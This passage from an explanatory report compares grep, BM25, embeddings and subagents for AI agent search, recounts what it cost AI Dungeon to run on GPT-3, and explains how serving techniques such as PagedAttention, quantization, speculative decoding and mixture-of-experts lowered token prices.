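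Many of the answers were exact dates, numbers or preferences that appeared word for word in the chats. Sen and colleagues say this may have favoured grep, and they do not claim that grep is better in general.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how wording affects code search. The study took descriptions of changes to software projects and checked how highly text search and embedding search ranked the files that the programmers had edited. The text search was mostly BM25, which ranks its results, unlike grep. Embeddings led by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the quarter of descriptions that shared only common words with the code, while BM25 led by 0.046 for the quarter that shared the rarest words.

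One change to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, shows how much such rankings can depend on the wording of the query. When the query was a language model's description of the problem, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. When the query was the programmer's own title for the change, embedding search ranked the file first and BM25 ranked it eighth, because the words "DOC" and "docs" in the title drew BM25 towards documentation files.

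Xue and colleagues then had a language model add likely function names and error terms to each description before the search. On changes from 2026, this raised BM25's score from 0.54 to 0.65. Embeddings scored 0.60 with the original descriptions. BM25 also caught up with embeddings on the other three sets of Python queries. An agent does much the same when it searches for "session" after a search for "authentication" has failed. This helps to explain why embeddings can outperform BM25 in tests of single searches but add little to an agent.

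### The software around the search

In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the harness mattered about as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93% of the questions correctly in Chronos, the team's own harness, but 77% in Claude Code. Chronos adapted its instructions to the type of question. When the harness saved the search results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search outperformed grep in five of the ten combinations. GPT-5.4's accuracy with grep fell from 93% to 55% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although it was searching the same conversations.

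Grep's ten wins out of ten are also weaker evidence than they look. Chronos gave the model 15 embedding results before every run, so its grep agent never relied on grep alone. A second experiment varied the number of irrelevant sessions. With all sessions included, apparently the same condition as in the first experiment, embedding search won in five of nine combinations. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos, grep led by nearly ten points in the first experiment, but embedding search led by 2.5 points in the second. With only 116 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about seven points.

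Xue and colleagues also tested a coding agent on 96 tasks, changing the search tool but not the model. The share of tasks on which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about four percentage points across grep, a keyword index and an embedding index. On a set of 30 tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% across setups with different models.

### A searching subagent

Many coding agents now pass searches to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The subagent runs the searches, reads the files and returns a short report, which keeps irrelevant text out of the main agent's context. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a single agent that searched an embedding index. The comparison used 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and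 its grades matched the majority view of three software engineers on 84% of a sample.

Overall, the embedding agent answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the subagent design 46.2%. Each correct answer cost $0.32 with embeddings and $0.74 with the subagent. In the last two columns below, the embedding agent's figure comes first:

| Model | Correct, embeddings | Correct, subagent | Tool calls per question | Input tokens per question |
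|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | 9.7 / 20.6 | 303,000 / 524,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | 11.4 / 15.5 | 404,000 / 466,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | 8.6 / 44.6 | 254,000 / 577,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | 3.5 / 40.1 | 34,000 / 761,000 |

Embedding search outperformed text search with every model, but Gemini 3 Flash accounts for most of the 19-point gap. The gap averaged about nine points across the other three models.

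The experiment changed both the search tool and how the work was organised, so it can't show that embeddings beat grep. Showing that would have required a third agent that used grep without a subagent. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues argue that developers choose between whole designs, which is fair, but a developer can also give grep to a single agent.

### Errors at the hand-off

The researchers traced the cause of every failed answer. Of the subagent design's 990 failures, 414 (41.8%) arose at the hand-off, where either the subagent did not return a usable result or the main agent did not use the result properly. In 91% of these cases, the main agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, most often about the wrong part of the code. This happened on about 13% of all the questions put to this design.

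Even if all 414 answers had been correct, the subagent design would have scored about 61%, below the embedding agent. Hand-offs may also have caused some of the partly correct answers, but the researchers did not trace the causes of those. The hand-off could therefore explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The main agent can't easily notice such an error, because 69% of the tool calls took place in the subagent's context, which the main agent did not receive. Suppose the dishwasher company used this design for its manuals. The subagent searches for "E14", opens the D300 manual and reports, "E14 means a clogged filter." The report leaves out the model number, so the main agent can't tell that the advice comes from the D300 manual and may not apply to a D310.

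The company could require every report to include the manual's name, the page and the sentence it relies on. Ordinary code could then reject a report from the wrong manual. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues did not test this rule, and longer reports would take up some of the space the subagent is meant to save.

The embedding agent's mistakes were also hard to spot, because it still gave an answer in 87% of its 631 failures. Its most common problem was that its searches never found the right code. But it had no hand-off where information could be lost.

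The test did not measure the main benefit of a subagent, which is keeping clutter out of the main agent's context. Each question began a new conversation, so that context held no earlier work. In a session that lasts for hours, a short report from a subagent may be worth some loss of accuracy.

### Trained searchers and large collections

Grep lists its matches in file order, so a search for a common word in a large collection can leave the useful lines far down the list. To address this, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GrepSeek*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters to search 21 million Wikipedia passages. A larger model first produced 10,000 example searches. It was given the answer to each question and worked backwards to commands that would find the evidence, but it could not use the answer as a search term. The small model was trained on these examples and then on its own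 attempts, with a reward when its answer matched the correct one. After training, it typically filtered the passages by one name, filtered the matches by a second and read only the first few results.

GrepSeek scored highest on five of eight benchmarks. Its average score was 0.523 out of 1, compared with 0.495 for the best embedding agent, which the team had also trained by trial and error. It did best on questions that required facts from several documents. It did significantly worse on PopQA, partly because an accented letter in a name could prevent an exact match.

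GrepSeek's results depend heavily on its training. When it was trained on the example searches but given no practice, it averaged 0.380, below the 0.437 of an embedding agent with no special training. A small model that is given grep without GrepSeek's training probably won't match its results.

Searching all 14 gigabytes of text took 5.4 seconds each time. An index of which passages contain each word cut this to 0.07 seconds. Building that index took 21 minutes on ordinary processors, while indexing with the larger of the two embedding models took 62 hours on a graphics processor. GrepSeek was still slower overall, at 7.9 seconds per question against 6.1, because it generated more text.

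In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small models trained to find code with embeddings needed fewer steps than those trained with grep, although one grep model was better at picking out the exact function. Developers can also combine the methods for large collections. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes systems that use a ranked search to choose a subset of documents, which the agent then explores with text tools.

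### Showing agents where a passage belongs

A search can find the right words in the wrong part of a document. An agent that searches Walmart's 170-page annual report for "operating income" finds figures for the American business as well as for the whole company, and needs the section headings to tell them apart. In September 2026 Ma, Lin and Parameswaran (2026), in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis*, gave agents an outline of each document's headings. The agents answered questions about contracts, financial reports, research papers and local government projects:

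| Agent's tool | Score without outline | Score with outline | Total cost without | Total cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grep | 0.55 | 0.65 | $22.50 | $34.80 |
| Embedding search | 0.51 | 0.71 | $24.70 | $35.00 |
| Reading a chosen section | – | 0.74 | – | $17.40 |

The outline helped both kinds of search and changed which scored higher. The best agent chose a section from the outline and read all of it, without using search. Both search tools returned only one extract of about 1,000 characters at a time, so part of this agent's advantage may come from seeing more text at once. Placing whole documents in the prompt scored 0.67 and cost $155.

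The outlines in the table were correct, which a developer can't count on. With headings extracted by software, the section-reading agent scored 0.73 and cost $20.

Agents may also ignore a tool that shows them how code is structured. In a pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), an agent had a tool for looking up which functions call each other but usually used grep instead. The researchers therefore added this information to the code as comments, where grep would find it.

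### Choosing a search method

For a coding agent, a developer can reasonably start with grep and a single agent. Grep needs no index and always searches the current files. For a stable collection that people ask about in their own words, an embedding index is worth keeping alongside text search. Xue and colleagues merged the rankings from embeddings and BM25 and got better results than with either alone, including on 539 queries they had set aside for a final test. They also tried predicting which method would suit each query, but this did not detectably improve on merging. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues indexed all 15 projects for 43 cents, but keeping an index up to date takes more effort.

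The dishwasher company could give an agent the headings of its manuals and let the agent open whole sections. The company has little reason to add a subagent for questions that one page can answer.

The experiments do not show how a single grep agent would have done on the August questions, or whether subagents are worth using in long sessions. None included the leading models of late 2026 or questions from a company's customers. To find out which search suits a product, a developer has to run both on its users' questions, in the harness the product will use.

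## AI Dungeon: what it cost to run a game on GPT-3

A coding agent sends everything it has found so far with each call to the model, so its later steps cost more than its first ones. AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the American startup Latitude, had the same problem in 2020. The player types any action, such as "rebuild the library", and a language model writes what happens next. Players want the model to make things up, which would be a fault in a support bot. Latitude paid for every turn, and players want to play for hours.

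### Two large bills

Nick Walton wrote the first version of AI Dungeon at a programming contest in 2019, while studying at Brigham Young University. It used GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which anyone could download for free. That December he released a much better version based on the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Players ran it on Google Colab, a free service for running code on Google's computers, but each session began by downloading the 5-gigabyte model. Google charged Walton's side 30 or 40 cents per download, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*.

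Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that the charges passed $20,000 within a few days. *50 Years of Text Games* puts the total at $50,000 in three days. The university laboratory that had been paying was about to end its support when Walton took the game offline. Fans then helped set up a system in which players copied the model from one another.

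That bill covered only moving the model, since Google's computers still ran it for free. Once Walton founded Latitude and put the game on the web and phones, the company had to pay for the computing too. In the summer of 2020, Latitude gave paying players "Dragon", which ran on GPT-3, and non-paying players "Griffin", which ran on a smaller version of GPT-3.

Spending peaked in 2021, when Walton estimated that Latitude was paying OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service a combined total of nearly $200,000 a month. He said the company spent about as much on its "AI employees" as on its human ones. The $3.3 million that investors put in that February would have covered bills of that size for about 17 months.

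These figures are approximate and come from a March 2023 CNBC article, reposted by Newsio. A Latitude spokesperson told CNBC that a call to the model cost about half a cent and that players made "a couple million requests per day". Two million calls a day at half a cent each come to $300,000 in a 30-day month, 50% more than Walton's peak. Walton's total also doesn't separate OpenAI's share from Amazon's.

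### Paying for the same story again

GPT-3 keeps nothing between calls. When a player types "open the door", the model has no record of which door, so Latitude's software has to send the recent story along with the new action. OpenAI charged for this text at the same rate as for the text the model wrote. At launch, the largest version, Davinci, cost $60 per million tokens. A turn with 1,000 tokens of history and 60 new ones therefore cost

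(1,000 + 60) × $60 / 1,000,000 = $0.064

or about 6.4 cents. A hundred such turns cost $6.36, and only 36 cents of that paid for new text. The other $6 paid for processing text that the player had already seen.

Limiting the history to 1,000 tokens already saved money. Suppose that each turn adds 80 tokens to the story, 20 from the player and 60 from the model:

| History sent with each turn | Tokens over 100 turns | Cost at $60 per million |
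|---|---|---|
| None (new text only) | 6,000 | $0.36 |
| The last 1,000 tokens | 106,000 | $6.36 |
| The whole story | 404,000 | $24.24 |

If the software sends the whole story each turn, the total cost grows with the square of the number of turns, so 200 turns would cost about $96. GPT-3 could not have accepted that much text, because 25 turns of this length would have filled its 2,048-token context window. With a fixed limit on the text sent, each turn costs the same however long the story gets, but the model no longer receives anything from more than about a dozen turns ago.

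An answer from the manuals bot, at 1,200 tokens, would have cost slightly more than one turn of the game. But a customer with a broken dishwasher asks only a question or two, while a keen player may take a hundred turns in an evening.

### What a player paid

Latitude charged a flat monthly fee. The App Store's *AI Dungeon* page from 2023 lists "legacy" subscriptions at $4.99, $9.99 and $29.99, a rough guide to what earlier players had paid. At Davinci's launch price, $9.99 would have covered 157 turns a month, or about five a day. A subscriber who took 30 turns a day would have cost Latitude $57 a month. The 2021 essay *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* similarly put the cost of very active players at scores of dollars a month.

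If the spokesperson's figure of half a cent is right, the average call cost far less than 6.4 cents. Unless Latitude had a large discount, most calls must have gone to smaller models or included less history. The same 1,060 tokens cost less than a tenth of a cent on Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered. If all two million daily requests had gone to Davinci at the launch price, with 1,000 tokens of history each, the bill would have been about $3.8 million a month.

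An extra hour of play costs the publisher of a conventional game almost nothing. Latitude's *Our Premium Trial Period* puts the cost per user of its premium models at 10 to 100 times that of traditional games. Because subscribers paid a flat fee, those who played most were the least profitable. Walton also discovered that marketers were adding to the cost by using AI Dungeon to write promotional copy.

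### Smaller models and shorter histories for free players

Latitude lowered the cost of a turn for free players by using a smaller model and sending it less text. Griffin later moved to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, according to Latitude's *About our Basic AI Models*. Free players also had to wait when they ran out of "energy", until Latitude replaced the waiting with advertisements in June 2022. Players objected, and Latitude removed the advertisements by the end of the year.

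In July 2022 Latitude began selling unlimited play on Griffin through the game store Steam for a one-time payment of $30. At Davinci's launch price, $30 would have paid for about 470 turns, so the offer made sense only with a much cheaper model. Latitude's *About Steam & the Traveler tier* explains that the company later cut its costs enough to give all free players unlimited use of Griffin.

The amount of story history the model could see remained limited for much longer. An early 2024 version of Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits* lists 1,000 tokens of context for free players and up to 32,000 for the top plan. The free player's 1,000 tokens had to hold the story as well as the instructions to the model and any facts the player had pinned, both of which Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* lists among the required elements. When the prompt is too long, the software usually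 cuts the oldest part of the story.

As a result, the game contradicted itself. A character who had died 20 turns earlier could reappear because the death was no longer in the prompt. Latitude concedes in *All About the Memory System* that a player's choices become "meaningless" if the model forgets them after a few thousand tokens. The saving therefore undermined the game's main promise, that players could do anything and their choices would count.

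### Summaries and retrieved memories

In 2024, Latitude introduced a memory system that replaces old text with summaries. Once a player has taken 12 actions, a model condenses the first six, with the replies to them, into a short "memory" that keeps the plot and drops the descriptive prose. It condenses the next six each time the player takes six more actions. The most recent actions stay in full so the player can still undo them.

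When the story no longer fits in the prompt, the software uses embeddings to find the memories closest to the player's latest action and adds them to the prompt. So when a player returns to the town of Castlebrook, the prompt should include what happened there before. The software also updates a summary of the whole plot every 15 actions to keep track of the story's general direction.

Summaries lose details, and neither the player nor the software can tell in advance which details will matter. The search can also miss relevant memories, as embedding search does elsewhere. If a player swore 200 turns ago never to harm a royal guard and now types "draw my sword", the oath matters, but its embedding may not be among the closest. The software also deletes the least-used memories when the store is full. Free players have room for 25 memories, which cover 150 actions.

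The system also adds to the cost, because each summary takes an extra call to a model. If a player rewrites an early event, the plot summary does not update automatically, and the player has to correct it by hand. Latitude says that summarising again after every such change could be very expensive, and that many stories are too long for the summarising model to process at once.

The 2021 essay proposed avoiding most calls to the model. Instead of typing freely, players would choose from about five actions, and the software would store each outcome for the next player who made the same choice. Once many people had played, most turns would cost no more than fetching a few kilobytes from a database. Players could also vote for the best continuations, which would improve the writing. By the essay's estimate, GPT-3 wrote well perhaps once in 20 attempts, and few players had the patience or money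 to generate 20 versions of each turn. But players would have had to share their stories and give up typing whatever they liked, and Latitude kept the free text box.

### Cheaper suppliers

By the end of 2021 Latitude had switched from OpenAI to AI21 Labs, a rival seller of language models, and had added free open models. Walton told CNBC that the monthly bill had since fallen below $100,000. The number of players may have changed too, so the lower bill does not show how much the cost per turn fell.

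The suppliers' case studies give more detail, but they are advertising. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) describes Latitude's move from a model with 178 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3, to one with 17 billion. AI21 concluded from experiments that the game did not need the larger model, and the smaller one also replied faster. Latitude used some of the saving for "Hydra", a mode that generates several replies and shows the player the best. AI21 said this made the quality similar to that of larger models, but published no measurements.

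CoreWeave, which rents out graphics processors, makes a larger claim in its undated case study, *AI Dungeon*. It reports that Latitude cut its computing costs by 76% by moving to CoreWeave from the big cloud companies, where it had been struggling to keep up with demand. It also quotes Walton as saying that delays fell by half. Some of the saving came from starting machines faster, which left fewer of them idle without making the service worse for players. Without dollar figures, it is impossible to tell how much the move contributed to the fall in Latitude's total bill.

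### Depending on OpenAI

While Latitude relied on GPT-3, it could not change OpenAI's price. It could lower its bill only by using the model less, but subscribers had paid for the better model. The 2021 essay described Latitude as "between a rock & a hard place".

OpenAI's content rules also affected the game. In April 2021 Latitude introduced a filter against sexual stories involving children, and human moderators read private stories as part of the process. The filter also flagged innocent phrases such as "eight-year-old laptop", and angry players gave the game bad reviews. The essay, written during these months, listed OpenAI's mandatory moderation among the game's problems.

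AI21 goes further and says that OpenAI's non-violence policy restricted swords and fights, which are hard to leave out of an adventure game. AI21 had an obvious interest in describing a competitor this way. Still, cost was evidently not Latitude's only reason to leave, since the case study quotes Ryan Seamons, Latitude's vice-president of product, as saying that the company wanted a partner who understood "the nuances of the creative use case".

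The switch came before OpenAI's prices fell. By March 2023 OpenAI was charging $2 per million tokens, or a fifth of a cent for about 750 words. At that price, the hundred turns that had cost $6.36 would have cost 21 cents. Latitude returned to OpenAI's models, but as one choice among several. According to a later 2024 edition of Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits*, a subscriber paying $49.99 a month got 32,000 tokens of context with the open model Mixtral but only 1,000 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, unless they paid extra.

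### How the game runs in 2026

Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* lists no current models from OpenAI. Free players can use several small models, including Wayfarer Small 2, which has 12 billion parameters. Latitude made it by further training an open model from the French company Mistral on adventure stories. Paying players can also use much larger models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Latitude still depends on outside companies to some extent, since it loses some models when their providers retire them.

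Specialised small models are cheap to run but less flexible. Wayfarer Small 2, for example, writes dangerous adventures in the second person ("You draw your sword"). It has trouble staying in the third person and may introduce conflict even when the player asks for a peaceful story.

The table combines the monthly prices in the September 2026 edition of Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits* with the context, in tokens, that each plan includes for three models:

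| Plan | Price | Stored memories | Wayfarer Small 2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | Free | 25 | 4,000 | 2,000 | – |
| Journey | $14.99 | 100 | 8,000 | 4,000 | – |
| Legend | $29.99 | 200 | 16,000 | 8,000 | – |
| Mythic | $49.99 | 400 | 32,000 | 16,000 | Credits only |
| Ultimate | $99.99 | 800 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 2,000–4,000 |

A free player now gets about twice GPT-3's context window, but a player who wants the best writing still has to accept a short history or pay more. Even at $99.99 a month, V4 Pro comes with at most 4,000 tokens of context, about 50 turns at 80 tokens each. Players can buy more with credits, which are spent each turn, so part of the price now rises with use. Latitude also has more expensive plans for people who want long histories with the most powerful models.

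The higher figure for V4 Pro requires "Optimized Context", a setting Latitude introduced in 2026. It relies on a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them on the next turn. A Latitude executive wrote in *How Caching and Optimized Context Works* (2026) that this makes models significantly cheaper to run and allows up to twice as much context. The setting disables some of the game's scripting features, probably because a script that changes text near the start of the prompt makes the stored results useless.

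Latitude's newer game, Voyage, which opened to everyone in August 2026, relies less on the story text. Ordinary software tracks the player's health, possessions and relationships, and the model receives this information with each turn. If a player loses a sword, the software can record the loss in a few words, so the model does not need the scene where it happened.

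## Serving software and the falling cost of a token: from vLLM to DeepSeek

Latitude lowered its bill by changing models and suppliers, but the suppliers still had to run every token through a large network. Between 2020 and 2026 they learned to do this far more cheaply. Better chips helped, but price studies attribute more of the saving to software and model design. GPT-3's dimensions are public, so anyone can work out which steps take the most time when a machine runs it.

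### GPT-3 on eight chips

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or weights, take up 350 GB at two bytes each. The A100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, has up to 80 GB of memory, so a machine with eight of them has up to 640 GB. For every token it generates, the machine has to move all 350 GB from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet*, one chip can move about 2 TB a second, so eight can move about 16 TB a second.

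The machine also has to read the key-value cache. In each of GPT-3's 96 layers, the network computes two lists of 12,288 numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to decide how much each earlier value should count. At two bytes per number, the stored keys and values take up

2 × 12,288 × 96 × 2 bytes = 4.7 MB

for a single token. A full context of 2,048 tokens needs 9.7 GB. If one user with a full context has the machine to themselves, each new token takes

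(350 + 9.7) GB / 16,000 GB per second = 0.0225 seconds

which is about 44 tokens a second. With 30 such users, the machine reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for everyone. Only the caches multiply:

(350 + 30 × 9.7) GB / 16,000 GB per second = 0.04 seconds

Each step now produces 30 tokens, or 750 a second in total. Each user's speed falls from 44 tokens a second to 25, but the machine produces 17 times as much. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $100 with one user and $6 with 30. (GPT-3's launch price of $60 was between the two, though OpenAI's real costs are not public.)

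These speeds are upper estimates because they count only the time spent reading memory. A real machine also loses time when its chips exchange results or wait for instructions. Arithmetic is not the limit here, since a token takes about two operations per weight and eight A100s have the arithmetic capacity for some 7,000 tokens a second. Even 30 users take up only about a tenth of that capacity.

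Prompts are cheaper per token to process than answers are to generate, because the server has the whole prompt from the start and can process its tokens together with one reading of the weights. This is one reason most sellers now charge less for input than for output.

### Keeping the batch full

A batch is a group of requests that a machine processes together. Simple serving software keeps the same batch until its longest answer is finished, so new requests have to wait. If four requests need answers of 20, 50, 100 and 400 tokens, the machine runs 400 steps, each with room for four tokens, but produces only 570 of a possible 1,600.

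Orca, a serving system presented in 2022, updates the batch after every step. When one answer is finished, the next request in the queue takes its place one step later. Engineers now usually call this continuous batching. It keeps the batch full, but the batch size still depends on how many requests' caches fit into memory.

### Storing the cache in small blocks

Nobody can tell in advance how long an answer will be, so the serving software of the time reserved one continuous block of memory for each request, often large enough for the longest possible answer. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in existing systems held tokens. The rest was reserved for tokens that the model had not yet written or never would, or was left unused in gaps between blocks.

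The team, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, built vLLM, an open-source serving program. Its method, PagedAttention, copies the way operating systems divide a computer's memory into pages. vLLM divides the cache memory into blocks that each hold 16 tokens. It gives a request another block only when its last one is full, so each request wastes space for at most 15 tokens. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records which ones belong to which request.

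For the dishwasher company's manuals bot, a 1,120-token prompt fills 70 blocks and an 80-token answer fills five more. Kwon and colleagues calculated that eight A100s running a model of GPT-3's size can cache about 60,100 tokens. That is enough for 29 of the bot's requests at once if the software reserves 2,048 tokens for each, or 50 if it uses blocks.

Requests can also share blocks. The bot's 200 tokens of instructions are the same for every customer, so vLLM can store a single copy of the 12 full blocks they occupy. This works only for text at the start of the prompt, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. In a translation test where every prompt began with the same 341 tokens of examples, vLLM's throughput was 3.58 times Orca's.

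In their main tests, Kwon and colleagues used models with 13 to 175 billion parameters and copied the lengths of real ChatGPT conversations. At similar delays, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests as a version of Orca that reserved memory for the maximum length. It handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as a version that was given the exact length of every answer in advance, which no real system could be. The team wrote both versions itself because Orca was not publicly available. It reported an overall gain of two to four times. With the largest model and short texts, vLLM's lead shrank because memory was plentiful and computation became the limit.

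Looking up scattered blocks takes time. In vLLM's own tests, the step that compares a token with earlier ones took 20 to 26% longer than in a rival program without blocks, although vLLM was much faster overall. In *vAttention*, Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found that paging slowed one widely used program for this step by up to 37% when processing prompts and up to 12% when generating answers. They also objected that engineers had to rewrite such programs to support paging. Their alternative also assigns memory only as a request needs it, but the chip's memory system keeps track of the pieces, so existing programs work unchanged.

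### Rounding the weights

Storing each weight in fewer bits, which engineers call quantization, leaves less to read and more room for caches. With four bits, a weight can have only 16 different values. If the permitted values are 0.05 apart, for example, the software stores a weight of 0.137 as 0.15. The same arithmetic as before gives these upper estimates for GPT-3 on eight A100s, in tokens per second:

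| Bits per weight | Size of weights | One user | Full contexts that fit | All users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 350 GB | 44 | 30 | 750 |
| 8 | 175 GB | 87 | 48 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 88 GB | 165 | 57 | 1,430 |

Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 almost doubles the speed for a single user but increases the output of a fully loaded machine by only 60%. A fully loaded machine spends most of its time reading key-value caches, which rounding the weights does not shrink.

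### Drafting tokens with a small model

Speculative decoding puts the idle arithmetic capacity to use. A small model drafts the next four tokens, say, and the large model checks all four at once, as it would process a prompt. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then adds one token from the large model. If it accepts each drafted token with a probability of 0.8, one reading of the large model's weights yields on average

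1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens

minus the time that the small model takes. On a busy machine the gain is smaller, because a large batch leaves less capacity idle.

The rule for accepting tokens can preserve the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the next word is either "clean" or "replace". The small model gives "clean" a probability of 80% and "replace" 20%, while the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The software accepts every draft of "replace" but only three quarters of the drafts of "clean", so "clean" appears in 60% of cases. When it rejects "clean", it writes "replace" instead, which brings "replace" to 40%.

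Some newer models include their own drafting component. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a small module in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, that predicts further tokens. LMSYS, a group that develops serving software, supported the equivalent module in DeepSeek V4 from the day of that model's release (LMSYS, 2026).

### Activating part of the network

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a trained router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*). It therefore needs about a fifth of GPT-3's arithmetic per token, although it is almost four times as large.

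The saving in memory traffic is harder to get. The machines still have to hold all 671 billion weights, and a batch of requests soon needs most of them. V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts in a layer for each token. If its choices were random, 30 tokens would involve 61% of the experts and 100 tokens 96%. With 100 tokens, each expert's weights would be read to process only about three tokens. To address this, DeepSeek spreads the experts over many machines and pools requests into very large batches, according to a summary by the Chinese technology news site Zhidongxi (2025). The machines exchange data while they compute, which reduces the delay from the extra communication.

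V3 also has a much smaller cache. For each token, it stores a compressed list of numbers instead of full keys and values. This takes 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 4.7 MB for GPT-3. GPT-3 needs 9.7 GB to cache 2,048 tokens, and V3 could cache about 138,000 in the same space.

### Which techniques can change an answer

Continuous batching, PagedAttention and shared blocks change when the machine does a calculation or where it stores the result, but not the calculation itself. Speculative decoding with the rule above may sample a different answer, but it doesn't change the probability of each answer.

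A developer who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers, even if the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the size of the batch. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the software picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

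Quantization changes the calculation. The effect is usually small at eight bits and tends to grow with fewer bits, but individual answers can get better or worse even when the average test score stays the same. DeepSeek avoided additional rounding by running its models at the precision it had used in training. A seller can also loosen the rule in speculative decoding and accept any drafted token to which the large model assigns a reasonable probability. This is faster, but it makes the answers more like the small model's.

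Mixture of experts and compressed caches are part of a model's design, and developers generally have to train the model with them. Both affect the model's quality, but running the model as designed does not make its answers worse.

A company that buys tokens through an API usually can't find out which of these techniques the seller uses, so a change in speed or price is also a reason for the company to rerun its own tests.

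### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its service, which ran V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The service used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight NVIDIA H800 chips. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the figures, the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. It found stored results for 56.3% of the input in a cache on disk.

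A machine processed about 73,700 input tokens a second (including those read from the cache) or generated about 14,800 output tokens a second. The output rate is roughly 20 times the upper estimate for GPT-3, even though the average output token had almost 5,000 tokens of context. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a machine must have been generating about 700 answers at once. If the cache had taken as much memory per token as GPT-3's, those answers would have needed more than 16 TB.

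At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072. By the same assumption, a million output tokens cost DeepSeek about 30 cents and a million input tokens 6 cents. DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned if it had charged for every token at R1's prices:

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input found in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
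| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

The total was $562,027, which exceeds the cost by 545%. Put another way, the profit would have been 85% of revenue.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, because it charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and gave customers a discount at night. DeepSeek didn't publish its actual revenue, but about 15% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the rent.

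DeepSeek counted only the rent, since 226.75 machines with eight chips each, at $2 per chip per hour, come to exactly $87,072 a day. It left out salaries, research and the training of the models. The figures show that a company could sell tokens at R1's prices, far below those of American rivals, and still earn several times what it cost to generate them, though they do not show that DeepSeek made a profit.

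### The price of the same ability

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, measured how quickly customers benefited from such savings. For each of six benchmarks, it chose scores that earlier models had reached and tracked the cheapest model that could match them. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The table gives three examples from its data, in dollars per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond consists of science questions at PhD level:

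| Ability | First price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's score on MMLU | $60 (GPT-3, November 2021) | $0.07 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024) |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (GPT-4, March 2023) | $0.12 (Phi 4, December 2024) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond | $6.00 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | $0.18 (Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025) |

The highest rates call for some caution because they all come from the period after January 2024, and some, including the one in the last row, are extrapolated from less than a year of data. Developers may also have trained newer models on material that resembles the benchmarks, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is.

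Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate many more tokens, so a price per token would make them look too cheap. In *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included them and calculated the cost of completing a whole benchmark. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and October 2025. This is the better guide for developers, who pay for answers rather than single tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, there was too little data to be sure that the price had fallen at all.

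### Hardware, competition and algorithms

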